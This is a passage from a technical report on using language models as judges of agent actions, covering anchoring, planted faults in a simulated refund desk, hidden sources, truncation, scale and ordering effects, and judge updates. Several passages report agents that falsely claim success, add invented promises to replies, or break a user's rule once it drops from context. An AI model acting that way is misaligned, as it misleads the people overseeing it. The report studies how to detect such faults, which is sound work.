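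A conversation does not avoid this repetition, because the model needs the earlier turns as input for each new answer. Caching makes the repetition cheaper: the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins the same way. The 12-model experiment's recommendations list the loss of caching as a drawback of fresh prompts. That is true for unrelated items, but the steps of one run share a log, so caching still works if each prompt puts the log first and the question last.

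If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, each turn costs the full price once and a tenth of it in every later prompt. The 4.3 million tokens then cost as much as about 540,000 uncached ones, which is four times the cost of reading the run once and about the same as a conversation with the same log. SOAP's limit of 8,192 tokens per prompt would give a similar total of at most 524,000 without caching, but the judge would not see the older steps.

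Fresh prompts may also make ratings less consistent. A judge without its earlier ratings in the prompt may give 0.6 to one useful search and 0.8 to another just like it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* notes that people whose ratings are noisy can sometimes calibrate better when they see earlier scores. A developer could put the same few rated examples in every prompt, although these would also influence the ratings. An equal shift in all ratings would cancel when training subtracts the mean rating, but Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the shift would be larger for steps that resemble an example.

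Facts are safer to carry forward than scores. In the date-parsing run, the note "step 1 found an old copy and the live file" helps the judge recognise the repeated search at step 5, while the note "step 1: 0.80" does not. Zhu and colleagues' method for research agents carries facts forward as a record of the evidence found so far.

Even a fresh prompt can contain verdicts from the log. An agent may write that all tests pass, or a second agent may comment that the last edit was wrong. Brown and colleagues' note in an assistant turn is reasonably similar to such a remark, and Sonnet still added 43% of the remaining errors. The remark can't always be deleted, because the judge may need it to understand the next action. It would be reasonable to add a warning to check such statements against tool outputs.

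Interleaving is hard to apply to step ratings because the agent's actions have a fixed order. A judge with the hindsight view could rate them in random order within one conversation, so that late steps aren't always rated last. But the judge would still see its earlier ratings, and the only direct test of interleaving had discouraging results.

If fresh prompts for every step are too expensive, a developer could use them only for doubtful steps. The judge would rate the run in one conversation, then use a fresh prompt to re-rate each step that scored between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. Earlier verdicts seem to influence these steps most. This method would miss any doubtful step that earlier ratings had pushed out of that range, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of the other steps.

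## Tool-use faults when the view and the question are varied separately

A developer who removes earlier verdicts from the prompt still has to choose what the judge sees and what it has to decide. Comparisons of judges often change both at once. *trajectory-judge* changes them separately, using tool-use runs that each contain one planted fault. It measures verdicts on whole runs, although the judge also has to identify the faulty step.

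### One planted fault per run

The setting is a simulated support desk for refund requests. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, and then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. The final reply may state only what the earlier results support. A fixed script follows this procedure perfectly and produces the clean runs.

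A program creates each faulty run by making one change to the tool calls of a clean run, called its clean parent, and replaying the calls in the simulator. The simulator does not enforce the procedure, so it will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility. There are six kinds of fault, with 50 runs of each, and four of the six leave the parent's final reply unchanged.

A judge's detection rate can mislead without its results on the clean parent runs. In the first round of tests, Qwen2.5-14B was shown only the request and the reply, and it flagged 76% of the runs in which the agent had refunded the wrong amount. It cannot have detected the fault, because the reply was word for word the same as in the clean parent. Instead, it flagged many replies that announced a refund, including those in 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs that ended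 in escalation because the deadline had passed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

The study therefore measures

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

A judge that flags every faulty run and no parent has Δ = 1. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a detection rate of 99% and a Δ of −0.01.

### Two views and two questions

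In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-14B judged all 300 faulty runs and 141 clean ones under each combination of two views and two questions. It saw either the reply alone or the reply with all the steps. For one question, it had to decide whether the reply resolved the request, and report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. For the other, it had to check each step against the procedure and treat a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure. Every prompt contained the whole procedure.

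| View | Question | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge could detect it only if it saw the steps, whichever question it was asked. With all the steps visible, the question still made a difference of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.38). That difference came from only two of the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. The next table gives Δ for the two set-ups that show all the steps.

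| Fault | Reply changed? | Judge the reply | Check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount after checking | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stops before acting and sends a holding message | Yes | 0.94 | 0.88 |
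| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Despite the low scores in the first two rows, a judge that passes a run with a redundant lookup may be answering its question correctly, because the lookup does not make the reply wrong. The judge flagged more than its instruction called for when it rejected all 25 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check but still paid the right amount and reported it correctly.

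Showing the steps and changing the question interact, so no single figure for the effect of the view is correct. Over all six kinds of fault, Δ rises from 0.15 in the first set-up to 0.84 in the last. Adding the steps while keeping the question about the reply raises Δ to 0.66, and changing the question then adds the remaining 0.18. In the opposite order, the new question adds only 0.01 and the steps add 0.68. A developer who compared only the first and last set-ups might wrongly credit the whole gain to showing the steps.

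The judge catches all 50 redundant-lookup faults when it is shown the steps and asked the new question. It catches 6 with the steps alone and essentially none with the new question alone. A developer who attributed the gain to the steps alone might add them to an existing prompt, keep the old question and still miss 44 faults. The household tasks showed a similar interaction, since hindsight improved JEV's ratings most when the question was whether the action had helped.

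### How far the perfect score carries

Even when the judge could see every step, it rarely caught invented promises. In the first round, one reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appears in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. It caught one invented sentence, about an apology voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. The prompt's procedure required the reply to be supported, so neither a missing rule nor a missing step explains these errors.

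The most relevant result for step ratings also comes from the first round. When the fault was an action the agent had taken, the judge that checked each step named the right step in all 209 cases it detected. However, these runs were short and contained one fault each.

The judge did much worse on runs in which Qwen2.5-14B itself acted as the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, and the judge, when shown all steps and asked the step question, flagged 6 of them. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs the checker had passed. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded as if the issue was resolved. None of the planted faults were of this kind. The results come from one model and one support desk, so the direction of the effects is more likely to hold in other settings than their size.

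The view also affected repeatability. The study reran the same prompts two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The judge shown all the steps repeated its first verdict in 392 of 400 runs, and the judge shown only the reply did so in 289. Perhaps a judge with little evidence is more affected by small differences in how the model runs.

### Hiding the source from judges of texts

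Every judge in these tests could read the procedure. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests judges that lack the material an output must be consistent with, such as a source document or the user's instructions, but it covers verdicts on texts rather than on agent actions.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information. The judge found nothing wrong in three independent runs where it saw only this answer. When the prompt also included the passages, the judge pointed out that the first one gave a price per square foot.

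Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but switching judges changed accuracy far less than adding the document did.

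A missing source does not always make a judge too lenient. On news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged most sentences, right or wrong.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A good summary by a person | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the person's summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

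Showing the judge the person's summary undid most of the benefit of showing it the article. The summary was only one of many acceptable ones, and the judge seems to have treated correct sentences as unsupported when the summary left out their content. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Agent tasks often allow several good routes, so a judge given one successful run as a reference may well penalise sound steps that the run does not contain, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

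### How much of the source the judge needs

The judge found almost as many errors with a small, relevant part of the source as with all of it. On answers written from retrieved passages, Gemini found 92.7% of the marked errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When Kumar and colleagues removed the nearest sentences and kept the rest of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

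Adding two to ten irrelevant documents alongside the right one lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing the right document with one from a different question did more harm. There were 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no document, 20.9 with the wrong one, and 7.5 with the right one.

Having the judge restate the source before judging also lowered its accuracy on summaries of long documents, from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were largely faithful. This is weak evidence that condensing a trajectory may also make a judge less accurate.

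The recall figures for answers written from passages are less certain than the false-alarm figures, because a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. When a program matched complaints by quoted text instead, the source no longer improved recall. The result for the 1,100 claims does not have this problem, because people labelled each claim directly.

### Revising answers on a judge's reports

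Kumar and colleagues also had the model that wrote each answer revise it in response to the judge's complaints. The main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The 1,080 responses had to meet 1,664 constraints in total, and initially met 84% of them.

| What the writing model received | Constraints satisfied afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
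| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw the instructions | 88% |
| The checking program's exact list of failures | 90% |

Edits based on the first judge's complaints fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the broken ones as violated, and the other 146 broke as side effects of the edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints satisfied fell over further rounds from 85% to 73%, 71% and finally 68%.

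Hiding the whole task from the judge is an extreme case. In a follow-up on the same 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if that part of the prompt had been cut. One round of revision still lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8.0 points, 13.9 points worse than revising without any complaints. Two repetitions gave almost the same loss.

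Hiding material from the judge did harm with both judge families that Kumar and colleagues tested, but showing it did not help with both. The table gives the change in percentage points after one round of revision. The question-answering judge always saw the question and lacked only the background facts, while the arithmetic judge lacked the problem itself.

| Task | Gemini, material hidden | Gemini, material shown | Haiku, material hidden | Haiku, material shown |
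|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints (IFEval) | −12.0 | +4.8 | −9.2 | +7.1 |
| Question answering | −3.7 | +1.3 | −7.3 | +15.7 |
| Arithmetic | −3.7 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 |

Gemini's small gain on question answering is within the margin of error, and its complaints lowered the arithmetic score even when it was shown the problem. Revising without any complaints also lowered the score on these two tasks, by 3.0 points on question answering and 19.3 on arithmetic, so the losses there are not all due to the judge.

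When step ratings are used to train an agent, a judge that cannot see a rule the agent followed may mark the compliant action down, and training will then discourage compliance.

### Cutting a rule and cutting routine steps

These results are relevant to truncation, however a developer chooses the cuts. Suppose a user writes at step 3, "Don't contact the supplier before Friday." On Wednesday, at step 40, the agent emails the supplier. If the user's short message is cut, the history no longer shows why the email is wrong. Cutting thirty steps in which the agent opened folders and read unrelated files would remove far more text but leave that reason in place.

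Kumar and colleagues state a condition for what a judge's model of its task may merge, and it adapts easily to cuts. Let c(H) be what remains of a history H after the cut, and r(H, a) the correct rating of action a given the full history. The cut is safe for that action if

c(H) = c(H′) implies r(H, a) = r(H′, a)

Without the user's message, a run in which the user set a limit looks the same as one in which the user set none. The email is wrong only in the run with the limit, but a judge that receives the same prompt for both runs cannot tell them apart. The zero for reply-only judges in *trajectory-judge* has the same cause, since the faulty run and its parent produced identical prompts.

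In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed one kind of content at a time from generated logs and asked five models to locate the faulty step. In these logs, a component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, and later steps faithfully update that record.

| Content removed from the log | Faulty step found, range over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 40–100% |
| Which reference the component selected | 0% |
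| Which record each reference stands for | 9–66% |
| Tool inputs, outputs and state changes | 81–100% |

Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool and state details as with the full log, and the weakest model's accuracy at least doubled. Without the selected reference, no model found the faulty step. Zhu and Pu built the logs in pairs that become identical once the selection is removed, so no model could have located the fault reliably. In a smaller test with another kind of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol also located none of the faulty steps without the decision, but it was still 96.7% accurate at recognising whether a run had failed. Removing part of a log can therefore make step ratings useless even when it seems harmless for verdicts on whole runs.

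The judge may name a single step even when the log lacks the information needed to identify one. Zhu and Pu told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" when the log did not single out one step. On detailed logs that fitted two steps equally well, Claude Opus 5 still named one step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first reduced the rate to zero for Opus and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for DeepSeek or Qwen.

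Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of context length in acting agents. Chen gave the model GLM-5.1 a rule and later a request that would break it. The model never broke the rule while it remained visible in a context of 5,900 tokens. When a summary that omitted the rule replaced the history, the model broke the rule in 60% of cases. Restoring the rule to the same summary returned the rate to zero. A judge given the summary that omitted the rule would also lack it, though Chen did not test judges.

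A judge that sees the rule also needs the facts to apply it, and cutting the history can remove them. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, found that a judge with the policy and a short record can match one that reads the whole run if the record keeps actions, recipients and amounts, but that such records can omit violations in the contents of messages. Other necessary facts may never have been in the log, so restoring cut steps would not supply them. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe actions that look valid but break a company policy because of facts the agent could not see, such as an attribute of a customer or document.

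A full specification doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an agent wrongly reports success. On customer-service tasks, five judges with five different prompts scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A further baseline that included the full task specifications also scored no higher than 0.65.

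Which steps count as routine also depends on the question. In the date-parsing run, a judge needs to see the first search to rate the repeated one, but not to check a later edit.

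## Rating scales, option order and several items in one request

A rating can also change when only the layout of the prompt differs, such as the order of the options, the number of levels on the scale or the number of items in one request. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from judging jokes, chatbot answers, summaries, essays and online comments. None of the experiments below measured ratings of agent actions, and the closest one used steps in maths solutions.

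### Order and labels in a choice between two texts

Agrawal and Mamidi ran the broadest test, with 702,000 judgments by three decision models: JEV, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity's Decider v1.1. For each of three kinds of text (jokes, chatbot answers and summaries), the models chose the better text in 1,500 pairs and scored 1,500 single texts, and the texts stayed the same throughout the test.

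To separate the effect of order from the effect of the labels "A" and "B", Agrawal and Mamidi showed each pair in all four arrangements. Take the text that originally stands first with the label A. Let p₀ be the probability of choosing it in that arrangement, p_L with the labels swapped, p_P with the positions swapped, and p_LP with both swapped. The effects of standing first and of carrying the label B are then

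d_first = (p₀ + p_L − p_P − p_LP) / 2

d_B = (p_L + p_LP − p₀ − p_P) / 2

If the four probabilities were 0.50, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.60, for example, placing the text first would lower its probability by 6 percentage points, and labeling it B would raise it by 4. The table gives the measured effects in percentage points. The last three rows compare a made-up note saying that 80% of earlier readers preferred the text with one saying that only 20% did.

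| Change | Texts | JEV | Clef Flash | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instead of second | Jokes | −2.3 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| | Answers | −2.3 | −0.1 | −4.4 |
| | Summaries | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Label B instead of A | Jokes | +3.9 | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| | Answers | −1.6 | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| | Summaries | −0.5 | +8.2 | −1.4 |
| Favourable reader note | Jokes | +13.5 | +4.8 | +27.8 |
| | Answers | +13.7 | +4.4 | +19.1 |
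| | Summaries | +12.7 | +7.1 | +22.6 |

Only the note about what readers preferred had an effect in a consistent direction. JEV always favoured the text in second place, but the Decider favoured the first joke and the second answer. Order did not affect Clef Flash, but the labels had a strong effect, favouring A for jokes and B for summaries. The labels affected this model slightly more than the note did.

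Swapping only the labels "1" and "2" changed between 9.4% and 16.5% of choices, depending on the model and the kind of text, compared with at most 3.2% when the request was repeated unchanged.

Even additions that carry no information changed JEV's probabilities. Its probability for the original first summary fell by 4.7 points when both summaries gained a field stating that their source was "Not provided". In another test, the models could also answer that neither text was better. When this option was listed last, JEV never chose it for chatbot answers, but including it still lowered the first answer's share of the probability left for the two answers by 2.9 points.

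Reversing the question caused the largest failure. When the models had to pick the less helpful answer instead of the more helpful one, Clef Flash picked the same answer both times in 67.7% of pairs, and its agreement with human preferences fell from 61.9% to 46.1%. JEV did so in 13.5% of pairs, and its agreement barely changed. A step judge could have the same problem with "is this action wrong?" and "is this action right?", so a developer should not assume that the two questions will get opposite answers.

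### Scales with more or fewer levels

A step judge usually rates one action at a time, which resembles Agrawal and Mamidi's scoring task more than a choice between two texts. Labels mattered much less in the scoring task than in the choice. Marking the text as A or B moved the average score by at most 1.35% of the scale, about as much as individual JEV and Clef Flash scores vary when the same request is repeated. Changing the scale had larger effects.

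For each text, a decision model gives a probability pₖ to every level k of the scale, from 0 to K − 1. The score is in effect the average level, which one can convert to a range from 0 to 1:

score = Σₖ k·pₖ / (K − 1)

Suppose a judge assigns probability 1 to "helped a little" on a scale of "did not help", "helped a little" and "helped a lot". The action scores 1/2. If the developer inserts "helped moderately" before the top level, the same answer scores 1/3. With a cut-off of 0.4, this change makes the action fail instead of pass.

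Agrawal and Mamidi compared each original scale with three-level and seven-level versions. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points of the scale, with the rank correlation between scores on the original and changed scales in brackets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order of the texts did not change. The jokes were edited news headlines.

| Texts | New scale | JEV | Clef Flash | Decider |
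|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes (4 levels originally) | 3 levels | −2.8 (0.963) | −3.5 (0.984) | −6.8 (0.988) |
| | 7 levels | −7.6 (0.973) | −5.2 (0.978) | −3.7 (0.984) |
| Answers (5 levels) | 3 levels | +2.2 (0.990) | +4.7 (0.980) | +0.8 (0.995) |
| | 7 levels | +1.4 (0.996) | −1.7 (0.984) | +0.8 (0.996) |
| Summaries (5 levels) | 3 levels | +5.9 (0.982) | +7.9 (0.908) | +1.1 (0.985) |
| | 7 levels | +2.6 (0.992) | −0.7 (0.938) | +0.7 (0.990) |

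The order stayed mostly the same except in Clef Flash's scores for summaries. The new scales also had new descriptions, so the number of levels is not the only cause of the shifts. For jokes, the top level changed from "Funny" to "Very funny" or "Extremely funny", so lower scores were partly correct. A shift can also be an improvement, as when JEV's average error against the human ratings of the headlines fell by 5.4 points on the seven-level scale.

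### Levels, rankings and cut-offs

Suppose a judge gives five actions the scores 0.81, 0.66, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.34, and a new scale lowers each by 0.076, the amount JEV's average fell for jokes. The order stays the same, so a developer who keeps only the best action makes the same choice. Training that subtracts the mean rating is also unaffected. But a filter that keeps every action above 0.5 now keeps two actions instead of four.

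Rankings are reliable only if all the scores compared come from the same scale. If half of an agent's runs were rated on a three-level scale and half on a seven-level one, the shift in scores between scales would look like a difference in quality.

A judge can score too high or too low on average without this showing in agreement statistics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a pre-registered audit of 12 language models as graders of school essays. On 977 Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. With a pass mark of 600, the strict judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then wrongly passed.

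Layout had an effect similar in size to those differences between judges. Eleven of the judges also gave some of the essays one overall score instead of five part scores. Depending on the judge, this moved the average score by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly −140 to +75 points.

### Several criteria in one request

Asking for five part scores in one answer also raises the question of whether a judge should consider several criteria together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had language models judge texts both with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric in one request. They used 5,003 pairs of text and criterion from nine sets of texts, which included chemistry answers, essays and dialogues.

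Judging the whole rubric at once, rather than one criterion at a time, cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It hardly changed how the language models compared with JEV. Across 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), JEV won four and lost four when the language models judged one criterion at a time, and won four and lost three when they judged the whole rubric. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

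Putting each criterion in a separate request did not make the judges err in different places. On a sample of JEV's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts when each criterion had its own request and 96.8% when one request contained the whole rubric.

This is reasonable evidence that whole-rubric judging does no great damage, but counts of wins and losses are a coarse measure because many individual verdicts could change without affecting them. The whole-rubric runs also came eight days after the others, and the model names used do not specify a fixed version. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether the questions in one request to a decision model influence one another.

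Sunkavalli found a clearer effect on part scores. Graders show a halo effect when their general impression of an essay pulls all its part scores together. Sunkavalli measured the halo effect as the correlation that remains between part scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. For six cheap judges and 125 essays, scoring each part in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

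That result supports using separate calls when a developer needs distinct scores, such as for an action's correctness and its efficiency. It does not show that the separate scores are more accurate, because extra random variation would also weaken the correlation. The judges' halo effect was also no larger than that of trained human graders on the same kind of essay.

### The order of the questions

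If one request contains several questions, their order may matter too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this with nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of online comments. They used a Rasch model, which separates the strictness of a rater from the item and the question. The odds of choosing answer k over the next milder answer are

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

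where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's reluctance to mark hatefulness, and τₖ the threshold for answer k.

The normal prompt began with mild questions, such as whether the comment was respectful, and ended with whether it called for mass killing. On 70 comments, reversing this order made four models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer, and these were the four that ranked lowest on a general index of capability. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). A factor of 1.84 lowers a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers to 35%.

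The likely explanation is contrast, since an insult may seem mild after a question about mass killing. But the reversed prompt also left out an example of dehumanising language, and it reversed only the first eight questions. The answer template kept its original order in both prompts, so the models probably wrote their answers in the same sequence each time. If so, the effect came from reading the questions in a different order, not from seeing other answers first.

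Asking each question in a separate request had little effect on most models. For six models, α changed by at most 0.18, or a factor of 1.2 in the odds. For MiniMax M2.5, it changed by 0.63, or a factor of 1.9. These are averages over all questions, so opposite changes on different questions could have cancelled out.

### Several trajectories in one prompt

One argument for judging several items together is that the judge can compare them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses this idea to train a model without human labels to find the first error in a maths solution.

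The method puts about 13 solutions into one prompt, each with a candidate position for its first error. A plus sign follows every step before that position and a minus sign follows the step itself. A language model then reads the prompt, and its probabilities for these signs measure how plausible the positions are. For N solutions with candidate positions jₙ, the joint score is

S = (1/N) Σₙ [ log p⁻(n, jₙ) + Σ_{t<jₙ} log p⁺(n, t) ]

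where p⁺(n, t) and p⁻(n, t) are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t of solution n. If a solution has no error, the minus term drops out and every step gets a plus. The solutions and signs earlier in the prompt serve as examples for the later ones. The trained model was then better at finding first errors than the original language model judging each solution alone. The scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, not the F1 used elsewhere in the report.

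| Maths problems | Untrained judge, one solution at a time | Model trained on the joint score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The paper attributes the gain to joint scoring, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the better model had also gone through 1,000 training updates. A fair control would train the same model on solutions scored separately. The trained model also rates each solution on its own when in use, so the result supports joint scoring as a way to train a judge, not as a way to prompt one.

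Joint scoring also had a serious failure. The score could become very high when every solution had the same candidate label, regardless of where the real errors were. This happened when the method marked the first step of every solution as wrong and when it marked no errors.

In an invented example, a solution's error is at step 4, and the model gives each of the four correct signs a probability of 0.8, so the right position scores 4 × log 0.8 = −0.89. When the model judges this solution alone, it gives a minus after step 1 a probability of 0.1, so that wrong position scores −2.30 and loses. But if the five solutions before it all have a minus after step 1, the model may continue the pattern and give that minus a probability of 0.9. The wrong position then scores −0.11 and wins.

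The researchers added a penalty that starts when roughly three quarters of the labels in a prompt fall on these two extremes. This prevents the worst case, but the penalty doesn't apply when half the solutions in a prompt share a wrong label.

Joint rating suits a step judge best when the items are real alternatives, such as two possible actions from the same state. The main danger is that the labels the judge has already given will influence the next ones, as earlier verdicts in a conversation can. A developer can avoid this and keep much of the comparison by showing all the items in every request but asking about only one. The other items could still make an action look better or worse by contrast, which the developer could check by placing the same action among different items and comparing its ratings.

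### Averaging over calls and over layouts

A developer who finds that ratings vary may simply ask the judge several times and take the average. This helps with random variation. In Sunkavalli's audit, a single call was enough for nine of the 12 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80, and two calls were enough for the rest. Reliability here means

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_repeat / k)

where σ²_essay is the variance between essays, σ²_repeat the variance between repeated scores of the same essay, and k the number of calls. The judge's bias does not appear in the formula, so a judge that scores every essay 189 points too low can still have a reliability close to 1.

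Layout effects behave like bias as long as the layout stays the same. Suppose an action's rating is its long-run average over all reasonable layouts, plus a layout effect with variance σ²_layout, plus random variation with variance σ²_call. With n calls spread evenly over L layouts, the variance of the average is

σ²_layout / L + σ²_call / n

For the random part, Sunkavalli's variance of 1,877 on the 1,000-point scale corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. For layouts, we assume an invented standard deviation of 0.05.

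| Calls | Layout part of the variance | Random part | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 0.00250 | 0.00188 | 0.066 |
| 12 calls, one layout | 0.00250 | 0.00016 | 0.052 |
| 12 calls, four layouts | 0.00063 | 0.00016 | 0.028 |
| 12 calls, 12 layouts | 0.00021 | 0.00016 | 0.019 |

Making 12 calls with the same layout instead of one removes only about a fifth of the typical error, while spreading the 12 calls over 12 layouts removes about 70%. Two calls are enough to balance the order of two options, because each option then appears once in each position.

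In Agrawal and Mamidi's study, the Decider's scores did not vary measurably between identical requests, so repeating a request would gain nothing. Other judges vary more. Rao and Callison-Burch found that about 3% of JEV's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes, and that GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items.

Lowering the sampling temperature can replace some of the repeated calls. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, which caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Setting it to zero made the scores more repeatable but moved the judges' averages by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so it did not correct scores that were too high or too low overall.

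Averaging makes sense only when the judge answers the same question in every layout. Changing the option order keeps the question the same, but the same words may have different values on a three-level scale and a seven-level scale. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the layouts share. Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays, with three calls per essay. On three of the sets, even the best judge was further from a human grader than a second human grader was.

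### When the model behind the judge changes

A judge that is stable today may rate differently after an update. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. All these models are now old, but the size of the shifts in their ratings is still informative.

| Update | Change in average score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
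| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than would be expected by chance. They differed in direction, even within the Sonnet family, so the effect of one update does not predict the effect of the next. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and changes in how the platform served them may have contributed.

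Agreement with human graders clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would move the level of the scores but not agreement. A developer who monitors agreement would therefore notice many updates, but would not learn how far or in which direction the level had moved.

Scoring the same essays with both versions measures the shift directly. With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, Sunkavalli could also remove the apparent 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, leaving an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

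The same check would work for a step judge, using a fixed set of recorded actions. The developer has to save the old ratings before the update, because the provider may withdraw the old version. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones.
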